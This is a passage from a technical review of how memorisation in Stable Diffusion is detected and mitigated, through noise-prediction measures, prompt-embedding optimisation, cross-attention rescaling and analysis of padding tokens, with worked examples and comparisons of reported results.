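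The test prompts probably favour the detector. Webster selected the captions for which a single denoising step altered the noise most, which is close to what $d$ measures at the first step. A prompt that leads to a copy without a strong early response was therefore unlikely to be selected. MemBench has the same bias more directly, because its creators searched for prompts with a large text-conditional noise prediction. The detector is good at finding copies that come with a strong early response, but nobody knows what share of all copying they make up.

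### Adjusting the embedding

The mitigation uses the same quantity as a loss, which is a number that an optimisation procedure tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_t, e) = \lVert \epsilon(x_t, e) - \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset) \rVert_2 .$$

Minimising it at every sampling step would be slow. Wen and colleagues found that lowering it at the first step also tends to lower it at the later ones, so they optimise only there:

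1. Compute the prompt's text embedding $e$ as usual and draw the starting noise $x_T$.
2. Run the U-Net on $x_T$ with $e$ and with the empty prompt's embedding, and compute the loss.
3. If the loss has reached a target value, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in $e$, and adjust $e$ with one step of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.05. Return to step 2, up to a maximum of ten adjustments.
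5. Generate the image in the normal way, using the adjusted embedding $e^*$ at every sampling step.

The model's weights don't change. Adam moves each number in the text embedding by roughly the learning rate at each step, so ten steps shift it by about 0.5 at most. Two steps already move the embedding about as far as the Gaussian noise that Somepalli and colleagues added, which hardly reduced copying. But Adam moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss, while the noise moves them at random.

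Wen and colleagues report that the optimisation takes at most six seconds on their hardware. It also needs more GPU memory than ordinary generation, because the gradient calculation has to keep the U-Net's intermediate results. An operator can limit this overhead by optimising only the prompts that the detector flags.

The target in step 3 keeps the embedding close to the original meaning. Wen and colleagues tried targets from 1 to 5. A higher target stops the optimisation earlier, so the image follows the prompt more closely but is more likely to be a copy.

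Target losses from different papers are not directly comparable. Majhi and Bagchi found from the code that the loss covers a whole batch of images, four in Wen and colleagues' implementation and ten in MemBench's. This loss is the square root of the summed squares, so it grows with the square root of the number of images. MemBench's target of 5 therefore corresponds to about 1.6 for one image, and Wen and colleagues' range of 1 to 5 corresponds to 0.5 to 2.5.

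### Ranking the tokens

The gradient in step 4 also shows which positions in the prompt matter most. If a small change to one token's vector would alter the loss a lot, that token is likely to be a trigger. Wen and colleagues score the token at position $i$ by the average size of its gradient:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \nabla_{e_i}\, \mathcal{L}(x_t, e) \rVert_2 .$$

In the prompt "A painting of the Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai", the two highest-scoring tokens are "Wave" and "Kanagawa". Replacing them with "Swell" and "Tokyo" greatly reduced the copying. Deleting "Great" and "by Katsushika Hokusai" removed more of the prompt, but the model still reproduced the print. An operator could therefore show users which words to change.

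In another example, "A pair of mountain goats stand proudly, high in the Rocky Mountains.", the two highest-scoring tokens are "goats" and the full stop. The full stop's score is for its vector in the text embedding, which can contain information from the whole sentence because the encoder is causal. Its high score may therefore have little to do with punctuation. Wen and colleagues changed "goats" to "sheep" and deleted the full stop together, so the example does not show the effect of either edit alone.

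Both examples also show the limits of rewording. The words "wave", "Kanagawa" and "goats" specify what the picture should contain, so a user who replaces them is asking for a different picture.

### Tests against random tokens and in an independent audit

To compare the method with random token addition, Wen and colleagues deliberately created memorised prompts. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 200 LAION images, each repeated 200 times, mixed with 120,000 other images that appeared once. The repeated images made up a quarter of the training data. They made five such models, each with a different set of memorised prompts, and compared the method at the five target losses with inserting 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 random tokens.

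Embedding optimisation gave a better trade-off than random tokens, with higher CLIP scores at a similar SSCD score. However, the test covers only copying that comes from repeating an image with the same caption, not template memorisation.

Majhi and Bagchi later audited the method on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 61 MemBench images that were still available online. For each image, they compared the median SSCD score of the pictures generated from its prompts with the medians for 300 non-memorised captions, with the same mitigation applied. They certified an image if its median was too high to explain by chance, limiting the expected share of false positives among certified images to 5%.

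| | No mitigation | Target 1.6 | Target 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified images, out of 61 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Images with at least one output above 0.5 | 39 | 21 | 9 |
| Outputs above 0.5, out of 1,811 | 447 | 73 | 21 |
| Share of memorised prompts that the method alters | – | 73% | 92% |
| Share of ordinary captions that the method alters | – | 6% | 42% |

The targets in the table are for single images. At either target, the typical output was no longer a detectable copy, whereas 11 images remained certified after random token addition. Occasional copies persisted, and at the higher target a third of the images were still copied at least once. Some of these copies may come from the 27% of memorised prompts that the method left unchanged because their loss was already below 1.6.

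The lower target removed most of the remaining copies but altered seven times as many ordinary captions, because the losses of the two groups overlap. The median loss was 2.5 for the memorised prompts and 0.9 for the ordinary captions, so a target of 1.0 falls within the normal range. The audit measured copying but not prompt alignment, so it does not show how much alignment the altered captions lost. Majhi and Bagchi also optimised one image at a time. Optimising a batch is a slightly different problem, because a lower loss on one image can offset a higher loss on another.

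### An objective with no term for meaning

Any change that makes the model respond less to the text lowers the loss, and no part of the loss measures whether the prompt keeps its meaning. If the empty prompt's embedding replaces $e$, the two predictions are identical and the loss is zero, so the best possible solution is an embedding that acts like no prompt at all. With "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz", the optimisation can lower the loss by moving away from the stored photograph or by making the embedding less specific about who should appear, and the loss does not distinguish between the two. Only the early stop and the limit of ten steps keep the embedding near its starting point.

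The analysis by Kim and colleagues makes this more precise. The text-conditional noise prediction is proportional to the gap between the two estimates of the finished latent:

$$\hat{x}_p - \hat{x}_\emptyset = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\big(\epsilon(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big).$$

At the first step, the estimate without a prompt is close to the average of all training latents, so lowering the loss moves the estimate with the prompt towards that average too. This removes details of the training image along with everything else the prompt specifies. It also weakens guidance, because the prompt's contribution to the next latent is the difference between the two estimates, multiplied by the guidance scale and a constant set by the noise schedule, so halving the loss halves this contribution.

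Chen and colleagues, who developed PRSS, note that reaching a lower target takes more gradient steps, each of which moves the embedding further from what the user wrote. They argue that these steps cause the loss of meaning, rather than the low value itself, because two embeddings with the same value can differ greatly in how well they preserve the prompt. This led them to develop re-anchoring, the part of PRSS that guides the image away from the original prompt. They also found that in some cases the value was low at the first step, but the text-conditional noise prediction rose sharply later in sampling and the memorised image reappeared.

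A simplified model from Kim and colleagues suggests how this can happen. Suppose that, before looking at the current latent, the model gives the training image probability $p$. The latent then provides evidence $\lambda$ for or against that image, and the updated probability is

$$\pi = \frac{p\,e^{\lambda}}{p\,e^{\lambda} + 1 - p}.$$

The starting probability $p$ is higher with the memorised prompt than with the empty one, while the evidence is the same for both. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 with the prompt and 0.001 without it. At the first step the latent is pure noise, so $\lambda = 0$ and the gap between the two probabilities is about 0.9. If optimisation lowers $p$ with the prompt to 0.05, the gap shrinks to about 0.05 and the prompt looks safe, even though it still makes the training image 50 times more likely than no prompt does. If the latent then happens to drift towards that image until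 $\lambda = 5$, the probabilities become 0.89 with the prompt and 0.13 without it, and the gap widens to 0.76.

The same formula shows why a small gap late in sampling is weak evidence about whether the output is a copy. Both probabilities approach 1 when there is strong evidence for the image and 0 when there is strong evidence against it, so the two predictions agree in either case.

Other methods lower the same measure without changing the user's prompt. One, described in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, adjusts the starting noise so that the text has less effect at the first step. However, the measure still contains no term for meaning. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* takes nearly the opposite approach by strengthening the influence of the prompt's content, without optimising the prompt or the noise.

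### Focusing on the copied part of the image

Wen and colleagues noticed that template copies tend to score lower on their measure than exact copies. The PRSS team examined the reason in an earlier paper, *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes local memorisation, in which the model copies only part of an image, from global memorisation, in which it copies the whole. Local memorisation includes template copies but is broader. In one case, a prompt that Webster had labelled as matching produced a picture that copied only part of the training image.

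When only part of the picture is a copy, the rest still varies with the starting noise. The original measure covers the whole latent, so these varying regions dilute the signal from the copied one. The detector may therefore miss the prompt, and then the embedding is not optimised. If the detector does flag the prompt, the loss also depends on regions that need no correction.

Chen and colleagues use the cross-attention weights of the end token to locate the copied region. In the last sampling step of an ordinary image, these weights are low almost everywhere in the picture, so a map of them is dark. In a copied image, the map is bright where the picture matches the training image, hence the name "bright ending". They generated 9,600 images, 16 for each of 300 memorised and 300 ordinary prompts. The weights were close to zero for ordinary images, clearly higher for local copies and highest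 for global ones.

The map, averaged over two of the U-Net's high-resolution layers, serves as a mask $m$ with one weight for each location. The masked measure is

$$d_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\big\lVert \big(\epsilon(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big) \circ m \big\rVert_2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry and $N$ is the number of entries in the mask. Dividing by the average weight makes large and small masks comparable. If the mask is the same everywhere, $d_m$ equals the original $d$. If it is bright in only a quarter of the image and zero elsewhere, the measure ignores the other three quarters and multiplies what remains by four. Chen and colleagues use $d_m$ both to decide whether a prompt needs optimisation and as the loss to minimise.

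For the evaluation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they labelled each image separately by hand, because a memorised prompt sometimes produces an image that is not a copy. The table shows the share of copies that each measure caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Type of copy | Measure | First step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Original | 62.9% | 95.3% | 56.0% |
| Local | With mask | 73.1% | 98.5% | 92.6% |
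| Global | Original | 93.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Global | With mask | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |

The mask helps with local copies but makes almost no difference for global ones, as expected from the formula. The gain is largest when averaging over all 50 steps, partly because the original measure performs so badly there. With ten steps, the gain is about three percentage points.

The mitigation results follow the same pattern. For local copies, with settings chosen to preserve the prompt, the masked loss reduced similarity twice as much as the original loss and lowered the CLIP score less than half as much. For global copies, the two losses performed almost identically. Chen and colleagues measured similarity partly with a new score that uses the same mask, which could favour their method, but the advantage also appeared in the ordinary SSCD score.

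The mask is available only at the end of sampling, so the method must first generate a complete image over 50 steps, which takes about two seconds on a consumer graphics card. With the mask, the "first step" column therefore no longer describes early detection. Chen and colleagues suggest that masks from earlier steps might work, since the pattern is already visible then, though weaker.

They also judged the masks mainly by whether they improved detection and mitigation, and left a direct comparison with the true copied regions to future work. Kim and Lee (2026) made that comparison in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* and found that the bright-ending mask also tends to mark regions that are not copies. When it does, part of the optimisation goes into weakening the text's influence where there is no copying to suppress.

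Kim and Lee locate copied regions by looking for pixels that have little freedom to vary. Simple content, such as a black background requested in the prompt, also limits variation, so they subtract the result for the empty prompt to isolate the effect of overfitting. They show that the text-conditional noise prediction approximates this difference, which offers an explanation of why Wen and colleagues' measure works and why the empty prompt is a sensible reference. In their tests, this approach matched the true copied regions better than bright ending did.

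*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) starts from a related quantity, the number of independent directions in which an image can vary under the model. This number is unusually low for copied images. The paper uses it to steer sampling away from copies and to identify the tokens that cause them.

### Adding direction to the measure

The original loss uses only the size of the text-conditional noise prediction. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) also uses its direction. The model's noise prediction gives, up to sign and scale, the direction in which a noisy latent would become more probable. When there is a lot of noise, probability changes about equally fast in every direction (isotropy), and the size of the prediction contains most of the useful information.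 When little noise remains, probability falls steeply in some directions and gently in others, so size alone is a poor measure of memorisation.

Late in the generation of a copy, the model heads for the same training image with or without the prompt. The text should then only reinforce the direction that the empty-prompt prediction already has. For an ordinary prompt, the text should add a direction of its own. Asthana and Belagiannis prove that the cosine similarity between the text's contribution and the empty-prompt prediction is at least

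$$\frac{1-r}{1+r},$$

where $r$ measures how far the situation departs from their assumptions. With $r = 0.1$, the similarity is at least 0.82. The assumptions already require most of the text's contribution to be nearly parallel to the empty-prompt prediction, however, so the proof does not establish that memorised prompts behave this way. The support for that comes from their measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where memorised prompts did show stronger alignment.

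Their measure combines both signals:

$$\mathcal{M} = \gamma_1 \cos\!\big(\Delta_{\text{low}},\, \epsilon_{\text{low}}(x_T, e_\emptyset)\big) + \gamma_2\, \lVert \Delta_{\text{high}} \rVert_2 ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the text-conditional noise prediction. "High" and "low" refer to the noise level that the network receives as a setting. The input is the same pure noise $x_T$ in both cases, so for the first term the network treats pure noise as an almost finished latent. This avoids having to generate an image first. Asthana and Belagiannis found the same alignment with real, nearly finished latents, but they have only an informal explanation of why the shortcut works.

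A small regression on 20 memorised prompts gave weights of $\gamma_1 = 2$ for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and $\gamma_1 = 0.1$ for version 2.0, with $\gamma_2 = 1$ for both. The table compares detection from a single image per prompt with two earlier measures, one of them based on how sharply probability peaks around an image. "Caught" is again the share of memorised prompts found at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the times are for ten prompts.

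| Measure | AUC, version 1.4 | Caught | Time | AUC, version 2.0 | Caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only (Wen and colleagues) | 0.976 | 89.6% | 0.4 s | 0.948 | 73.9% | 0.8 s |
| Sharpness | 0.987 | 90.8% | 5.4 s | 0.959 | 74.0% | 14.6 s |
| Size and direction | 0.994 | 93.5% | 1.1 s | 0.953 | 79.1% | 2.2 s |

Adding direction modestly improves a measure that was already good. Direction alone is much weaker. It detects 42% of memorised prompts on both versions, and its AUC falls from 0.923 on version 1.4 to 0.779 on version 2.0. Asthana and Belagiannis attribute the fall to partial copies, which most of the prompts for version 2.0 produce. The regions that are not copied make the two predictions point in different directions, which weakens the alignment. The gain from adding direction on version 2.0 varies with the random seed, and it was only one percentage point in a separate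 comparison with a single seed.

For mitigation, they follow Wen and colleagues' procedure with $\mathcal{M}$ as the loss. The original loss cannot go below zero, but their targets for version 1.4 range from −0.2 to −1.0. $\mathcal{M}$ can be negative only if the cosine is negative, meaning that the text's contribution points against the empty-prompt prediction. For version 2.0 the target is always −1.0, but with a weight of 0.1 on the cosine, $\mathcal{M}$ can never fall below −0.1. The early stop therefore never takes effect, and only the number of optimisation steps, from one to ten, limits how far the embedding moves.

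Asthana and Belagiannis tested this on MemBench's 3,000 prompts for version 1.4 and Webster's 219 for version 2.0, with five settings for each. At the same CLIP score, their images were clearly less similar to the training images than those made with the original loss, and they also scored higher for visual appeal. The sharpness measure did about as well on prompt alignment for version 1.4 and slightly better for version 2.0, but takes several times longer to compute.

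## Rescaling cross-attention away from trigger tokens

Attention rescaling changes the cross-attention weights instead of the prompt or its embedding. Ren and colleagues developed one such method after comparing these weights for Webster's memorised prompts with those for 500 ordinary prompts written by GPT-4. They ran their main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a smaller set of checks on version 2.0.

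### Where the attention goes

For ordinary prompts, most of the attention goes to the beginning token, whose vector alone contains nothing about the prompt. Its average share is above 80% at every sampling step and rises towards the end. The weights at each location must sum to 1, even where the text has little influence, and the beginning token can take the weight that the other tokens don't. The remaining attention, less than 20%, is evidently enough to convey the prompt's meaning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the beginning token's share rises because the text matters less once the main body of the image has formed and the remaining steps mostly remove noise.

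For memorised prompts, a few tokens keep a large share of the attention from the first step to the last, leaving less for the beginning token. Ren and colleagues call these trigger tokens, which can be prompt words or summary tokens. They need not be the tokens that rank highest by Wen and colleagues' gradients, because a token with a moderate attention weight and a large value vector can contribute more than one with a large weight and a small value vector.

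Memorised prompts seem to draw some attention away from the beginning token, but usually not most of it, and probably less than Ren and colleagues imply. They write that the token gets very little attention during memorised generation, and their example shows this. But *You Don't Need All That Attention* found that it received most of the attention for both memorised and ordinary prompts. Its share was so large that the paper's plots omit it to keep the other tokens visible.

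Which tokens gain attention depends on the kind of copy. In matching prompts, which reproduce the image they were paired with in training, the summary tokens together receive more attention than the words, while in retrieval and template prompts the words receive more. Ren and colleagues attribute this to how much the captions have in common. Matching captions share little, so the model can easily tie one caption to one image through the summary tokens, which carry information from the whole sentence. Retrieval and template captions come in groups that share a sentence pattern and a few identical words, and the model can overfit to those words and ignore the rest.

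For all three kinds, attention to the summary tokens falls more slowly during sampling than for ordinary prompts. Ren and colleagues conjecture that different regions of an ordinary picture come to rely on different words, whereas the same triggers can guide every region of a copy.

Attention to the summary tokens can fall slowly without being higher than usual, because a share that starts low and stays low also falls slowly. For template copying on version 2.0, *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that the end token receives less attention than it does for ordinary prompts in the early steps, and about the same later on. A method that suppresses the summary tokens therefore has no excess attention on the end token to remove in these cases.

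### Attention entropy

To measure how widely attention spreads over the tokens, Ren and colleagues use entropy:

$$E_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i \log \bar a_i ,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the share of attention that token $i$ receives at step $t$, averaged over all layers, heads and image locations, and $N$ is 77. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if one token gets everything and 4.34 if all 77 get equal shares.

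On version 1.4, memorised prompts have lower attention entropy than ordinary prompts at the first sampling step, but higher entropy later. Concentrating attention on a few triggers lowers the entropy of memorised prompts, but ordinary prompts concentrate attention too, on the beginning token, and do so more as sampling goes on.

An invented example shows how the order reverses. Suppose an ordinary prompt gives the beginning token 80% of the attention at the first step and 95% at the last, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 76 positions. Its entropy falls from 1.37 to 0.42. If a memorised prompt gives 60% to the beginning token and 20% to each of two triggers at every step, its entropy stays at 0.95, which is lower than the ordinary prompt's at the first step and higher at the last.

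Ren and colleagues explain the lower entropy of memorised prompts at the first step by arguing that an ordinary prompt needs information from many tokens as the image forms, whereas a memorised one needs only its triggers. This cannot be a general rule, because on version 2.0 memorised prompts have higher entropy from the start and no reversal occurs. Kim and No's summary of the finding, that memorised prompts have lower entropy, fits only the early steps on version 1.4.

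Because the attention is averaged over locations before the entropy is calculated, high entropy can come from locations that each spread their attention widely or from locations that focus on different tokens. For example, if half the locations in a picture put all their attention on "dogs" and the other half put all of theirs on "grass", each location has an entropy of 0, but the average shares are 50% each, which gives an entropy of 0.69.

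Attention entropy is also a poor guide to how strongly the text affects the image, which embedding optimisation measures by the size of the text-conditional noise prediction. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* compared that size with a normalised entropy over the prompt's words alone, during ten early steps on version 1.4. The correlation was weakly positive (0.20) across memorised prompts and negative (−0.43) across ordinary ones. Allowing for prompt length hardly changed either figure.

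Even so, entropy can help to detect memorised prompts. Ren and colleagues tested two detectors. One averages over the last fifth of the sampling steps, $T_D = T/5$:

$$D = \frac{1}{T_D}\sum_{t=0}^{T_D-1}\Big( E_t + \big|E_t^{\text{summary}} - E_T^{\text{summary}}\big| \Big).$$

$E_t^{\text{summary}}$ includes only the summary tokens' terms, so the second part measures how much these have changed since the first step. According to the paper's own finding, this change should be smaller for memorised prompts, so it is unclear why adding it helps. The other detector needs only the first step. It uses the entropy of a single U-Net layer, the fourth of 16, because memorised and ordinary prompts already differ clearly there, whereas they overlap in many other layers.

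At a false-positive rate of 3%, the averaged detector caught 99.7% of memorised prompts on version 1.4 and 88% on version 2.0. The single-layer detector caught about 98% on both versions, in 0.12 and 0.28 seconds respectively. In the same test, Wen and colleagues' measure, also with one step and one image, caught 84% on version 1.4 and 58% on version 2.0.

The single-layer result may be somewhat optimistic. The plots showing which layers best separate memorised from ordinary prompts use the same two sources of prompts as the test. The memorised prompts are web captions, many of them headlines or product titles, while GPT-4 wrote all the ordinary ones, so part of the difference in attention could come from writing style.

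### Removing the tokens with little attention

A token can receive a lot of attention without being necessary for the copy. Ren and colleagues checked for this with the removal test in which the model still reproduced memorised images after losing the 60% of tokens with the least attention. They used the same starting noise throughout and never removed the beginning token.

Setting a token's attention score to minus infinity removes it from cross-attention by making its weight zero. Unlike deleting the word from the prompt, this leaves whatever information the encoder has already passed from that token into the vectors of later ones. If the trigger word comes early in the prompt, for example, the summary tokens can still carry its influence.

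There are 76 removable positions, so 60% is about 46. The memorised images changed quickly only after about 90% were removed, which left about eight.

This fits the idea that the copy depends on a few tokens that receive a lot of attention. However, memorised images change little under many disturbances, including new starting noise, so some resistance to removing tokens is expected whatever role attention plays. The rapid change after 90% is more specific evidence, because it coincides with removing the tokens that had received the most attention.

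The test also measures copying only indirectly, because it compares each image with the one the model first generated from the same prompt and noise, not with the training image. For a memorised prompt, that first image is usually a copy of the training image, but a falling score shows only that the image has changed.

### Masking the summary tokens and boosting the beginning token

The mitigation method has two parts. It removes the summary tokens altogether, and it moves attention from the prompt's words back to the beginning token. If $s_1, \dots, s_N$ are the scores at one image location and the last $S$ positions hold the summary tokens, the new scores are

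$$s' = (C s_1,\; s_2,\; \dots,\; s_{N-S},\; -\infty,\; \dots,\; -\infty).$$

The factor $C$ is greater than 1. Ren and colleagues mostly use values between 1.1 and 1.25. The method needs no gradients and no extra runs of the U-Net.

The table shows how each part affects the weights in an invented example with six tokens. The beginning token has a score of 4, the trigger word in the prompt has 3, two ordinary words have 1 each, and two summary tokens have 2 each.

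| Token | Score | Unchanged | Mask only | C = 1.25 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 4 | 57.5% | 68.1% | 78.6% | 85.3% |
| Trigger word | 3 | 21.2% | 25.1% | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Each ordinary word | 1 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Each summary token | 2 | 7.8% | 0 | 3.9% | 0 |

The values in the unchanged column are $e^4 = 54.6$, $e^3 = 20.1$, $e^2 = 7.4$ and $e^1 = 2.7$, each divided by 94.9, the total over the six tokens. Multiplying the beginning token's score by 1.25 raises it from 4 to 5, which increases its term in the sum from 54.6 to 148.4. With both parts in place, the beginning token's share is 85.3%, within the range that Ren and colleagues measured for ordinary prompts.

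Used alone, the mask raises the trigger word's share of attention from 21.2% to 25.1%. The weights must sum to 1, so the remaining tokens gain what the summary tokens lose, in proportion to their existing weights. The mask removes a trigger that is a summary token, but it can make the problem worse when the trigger is a word, and the method then depends on the boost to the beginning token.

The boost does not single out the trigger. In every column of the table, the trigger has 7.4 times the weight of an ordinary word, because their ratio is $e^{3-1}$ and neither score changes. Ren and colleagues write that rescaling gives a larger reduction to tokens with more attention, and they support this with a derivative. If $a_i$ is the weight of any token other than the beginning token, their result simplifies to

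$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial C} = -\,s_1\, a_1\, a_i .$$

The reduction is proportional to $a_i$, so a token with more attention loses more in absolute terms. In the example, the trigger loses 9.6 percentage points and each ordinary word loses 1.3. But the relative change, found by dividing by $a_i$, is $-s_1 a_1$ for every token, so all three words lose 45% of their weight. The method weakens the whole prompt evenly, including the words needed for the picture, whereas later methods reduce the attention to selected tokens.

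The derivative also shows that multiplying the beginning token's score, $s_1$, by 1.25 raises its weight if the score is positive, leaves it unchanged if the score is zero, and lowers it if the score is negative. A large share of the attention does not guarantee a positive score, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 5 from every score in the example leaves all the weights unchanged, with 57.5% on the beginning token, but that token's score becomes −1. Multiplying it by 1.25 then lowers the token's share to 51.3% if there is no mask.

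The strength of the boost therefore varies across the U-Net. The beginning token's weight grows by a factor of $e^{(C-1)s_1}$ relative to any other unmasked token. With $C = 1.25$, this factor is 2.7 for a score of 4 and 7.4 for a score of 8. In later tests, copying fell steadily as $C$ rose, which suggests that the scores are positive often enough for the method to work as intended. Adding a fixed amount to the beginning token's score would avoid the dependence on the score's sign.

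### What the method does to copying and speed

On version 1.4, the method reduced the average similarity to the training image from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3, depending on $C$. Ren and colleagues found no increase in running time. Embedding optimisation reduced copying about as much but was 20% slower.

They compared the mask alone, the rescaling alone and both together, using example images generated with two random seeds per prompt. Some copies remained with either part alone, but none remained in these examples with both. This is consistent with some copies depending mainly on summary tokens and others on words, but the comparison includes no scores, so it does not show how much each part contributes.

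Raising $C$ to 2 also prevented copying, but the pictures could lose the identity and appearance of the celebrities named in the prompts. In the worked example, this setting raises the beginning token's score to 8 and its share to about 99%, with or without the mask, which leaves about 1% or less for all the prompt's words together. A name such as "Ann Graham Lotz" then has very little influence on the picture.

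Other researchers have measured longer running times. Kim and No report that the method takes 3.37 seconds per image, against 3.17 for their own, which takes almost exactly as long as ordinary generation. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports 15.3 seconds on version 1.4, against 7.6 for ordinary generation. The delay probably comes from the implementation, because rescaling scores takes very little computation compared with running the U-Net, and another method that changes attention scores took only 7.8 seconds in the same test.

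### Better FID, weaker prompt alignment

Ren and colleagues say that the method preserves image quality, and their numerical evidence is an improved FID. They calculated it by comparing images generated from both the memorised prompts and the 500 ordinary prompts with 10,000 LAION images. They conclude that an operator can apply the method to every prompt without first checking which are memorised.

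FID can improve simply because there are fewer copies. For a single image feature, it reduces to

$$(m_g - m_r)^2 + (\sigma_g - \sigma_r)^2,$$

where $m$ is the average of the feature, $\sigma$ is its spread, and the subscripts stand for generated and real images. Suppose that the averages agree and the real spread is 1, but copying has reduced the generated spread to 0.5. The result is 0.25. If suppressing the copies raises the generated spread to 0.8, the result falls to 0.04.

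FID is calculated without the prompts, so shuffling the generated images among the prompts would not change it. A better FID is therefore good evidence that the images became more varied, but it doesn't measure whether they still show what the user asked for. The CLIP score would test this, but Ren and colleagues report it only for a separate method that acts during training.

*Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* reports the missing scores. It tests the method on 500 prompts for version 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0, with ten images per prompt.

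| Version | C | SSCD score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | No mitigation | 0.544 | 0.301 | −0.01 |
| 1.4 | 1.15 | 0.309 | 0.273 | −0.12 |
| 1.4 | 1.25 | 0.278 | 0.266 | −0.21 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.266 | 0.263 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | No mitigation | 0.295 | 0.264 | −0.43 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.257 | 0.251 | −0.65 |
| 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.249 | 0.248 | −0.70 |
| 2.0 | 1.35 | 0.234 | 0.237 | −0.84 |

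On version 1.4, the method roughly halved the SSCD score at $C = 1.25$ and lowered the CLIP score by about 12%. Most of the reduction in similarity was already present at $C = 1.15$. Going from 1.15 to 1.3 lowered similarity by only another 0.04 but doubled the loss in ImageReward, so the small further reduction doesn't justify higher values of $C$. On version 2.0, similarity started lower and fell by only 16% at $C = 1.25$, but the losses in ImageReward were larger than on version 1.4.

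Kim and No also found a loss of alignment. With $C = 1.25$ on Webster's 500 prompts, the CLIP score was 0.26, compared with 0.31 for embedding optimisation, and a measure of visual appeal was lower too. But the method suppressed the original picture far more strongly, with a similarity to the image generated without mitigation of 0.20, against 0.65 for embedding optimisation. On their own 458 prompts, which reliably reproduce a single training image, similarity was 0.09 and the CLIP score was 0.30, 0.02 below that of embedding optimisation.

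The method therefore seems to suit verbatim copies better than template copies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports the two separately, using only prompts that score above 0.7 without mitigation and the value of $C$ that reduced copying most without lowering the CLIP score too much. For verbatim copies on version 1.4, the SSCD score fell from 0.875 to 0.113. For template copies, it fell only from 0.776 to 0.602 on version 1.4 and from 0.735 to 0.356 on version 2.0. Embedding optimisation reduced template copying more than rescaling did on both versions.

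The attention measurements may explain this. In matching prompts, much of the attention is on the summary tokens, and the mask removes all of that attention. In template prompts, more of the attention is on the words, so the mask removes less and shifts the summary tokens' share to the remaining tokens, including any trigger. Only the boost to the beginning token then weakens the trigger, and it weakens the rest of the prompt just as much.

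Masking also discards information that the picture may need. The summary tokens include the end token and the padding. Kim and No attribute the padding's large role in version 1.4 to its vectors being near-copies of the end token's. In examples from *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, removing the end token from a prompt for a baby produced a group of people, while removing only the padding still produced a baby. With "Squirrel eating a burger", an ordinary prompt that doesn't lead to a copy, removing the padding largely kept the scene, but removing the end token changed what the squirrel was doing with the burger.

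## Which text embeddings carry the copied image

Kim and No tested the parts of the text embedding separately on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to find out which positions a copied image depends on. It depended mostly on the padding, which contains no words. The padding and the end token are both summary tokens, but removing the padding had a different effect on the pictures of the baby and the squirrel than removing the end token.

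### Many copies of one summary

Their proposed explanation starts with a difference in how CLIP and Stable Diffusion use the end token. CLIP's training optimises only that token's vector to represent the sentence, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 repeats the token in every unused position. Each repeat comes after the whole prompt, so the encoder gives it nearly the same vector as the first one. The prompt "Living in the Light with Ann Graham Lotz" is nine tokens long, so the U-Net receives 67 nearly identical summaries of it, one from the end token and 66 from the padding.

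In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) had already found this redundancy with ordinary prompts. They rebuilt the summary vectors as mixtures of a few shared components. Across 100 images, about eight components were enough on average to reproduce the original picture almost exactly.

Kim and No argue that the repetition gives the summary too much influence and makes the model overfit to particular images, especially when the prompt is short. They note that all the memorised prompts in earlier research have fewer than 40 tokens. This is weak evidence, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads with "!" instead of the end token, yet Webster's prompts for version 2 are about as short as those for version 1, with an average of 21.5 tokens against 19.7.

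### Masking one part at a time

In their main experiments, Kim and No used their 458 filtered prompts, each of which reliably reproduces a single training image. They either masked part of the embedding by setting its vectors to zero or overwrote it with vectors from another part. They then measured the SSCD similarity between each result and the image from the unmodified embedding, so a score of 1 means no change. Because the unmodified image is a copy for these prompts, a low score means that the copy is gone.

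| Prompt words | End token | Padding | SSCD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Masked | Kept | 0.95 |
| Kept | Kept | Replaced with the end vector | 0.85 |
| Replaced with the average padding vector | Replaced with the average padding vector | Kept | 0.50 |
| Replaced with the end vector | Kept | Replaced with the end vector | 0.49 |
| Masked | Kept | Kept | 0.42 |
| Kept | Kept | Masked | 0.07 |
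| Kept | Masked | Masked | 0.04 |

Masking the end token barely changes the picture, but masking the padding removes the copy, even though the end token and all the words remain. The word vectors and a single end vector, which summarises the prompt, are therefore not enough to reproduce the training image. Repeating the end vector in every position after the beginning token restores much of the picture without any word vectors.

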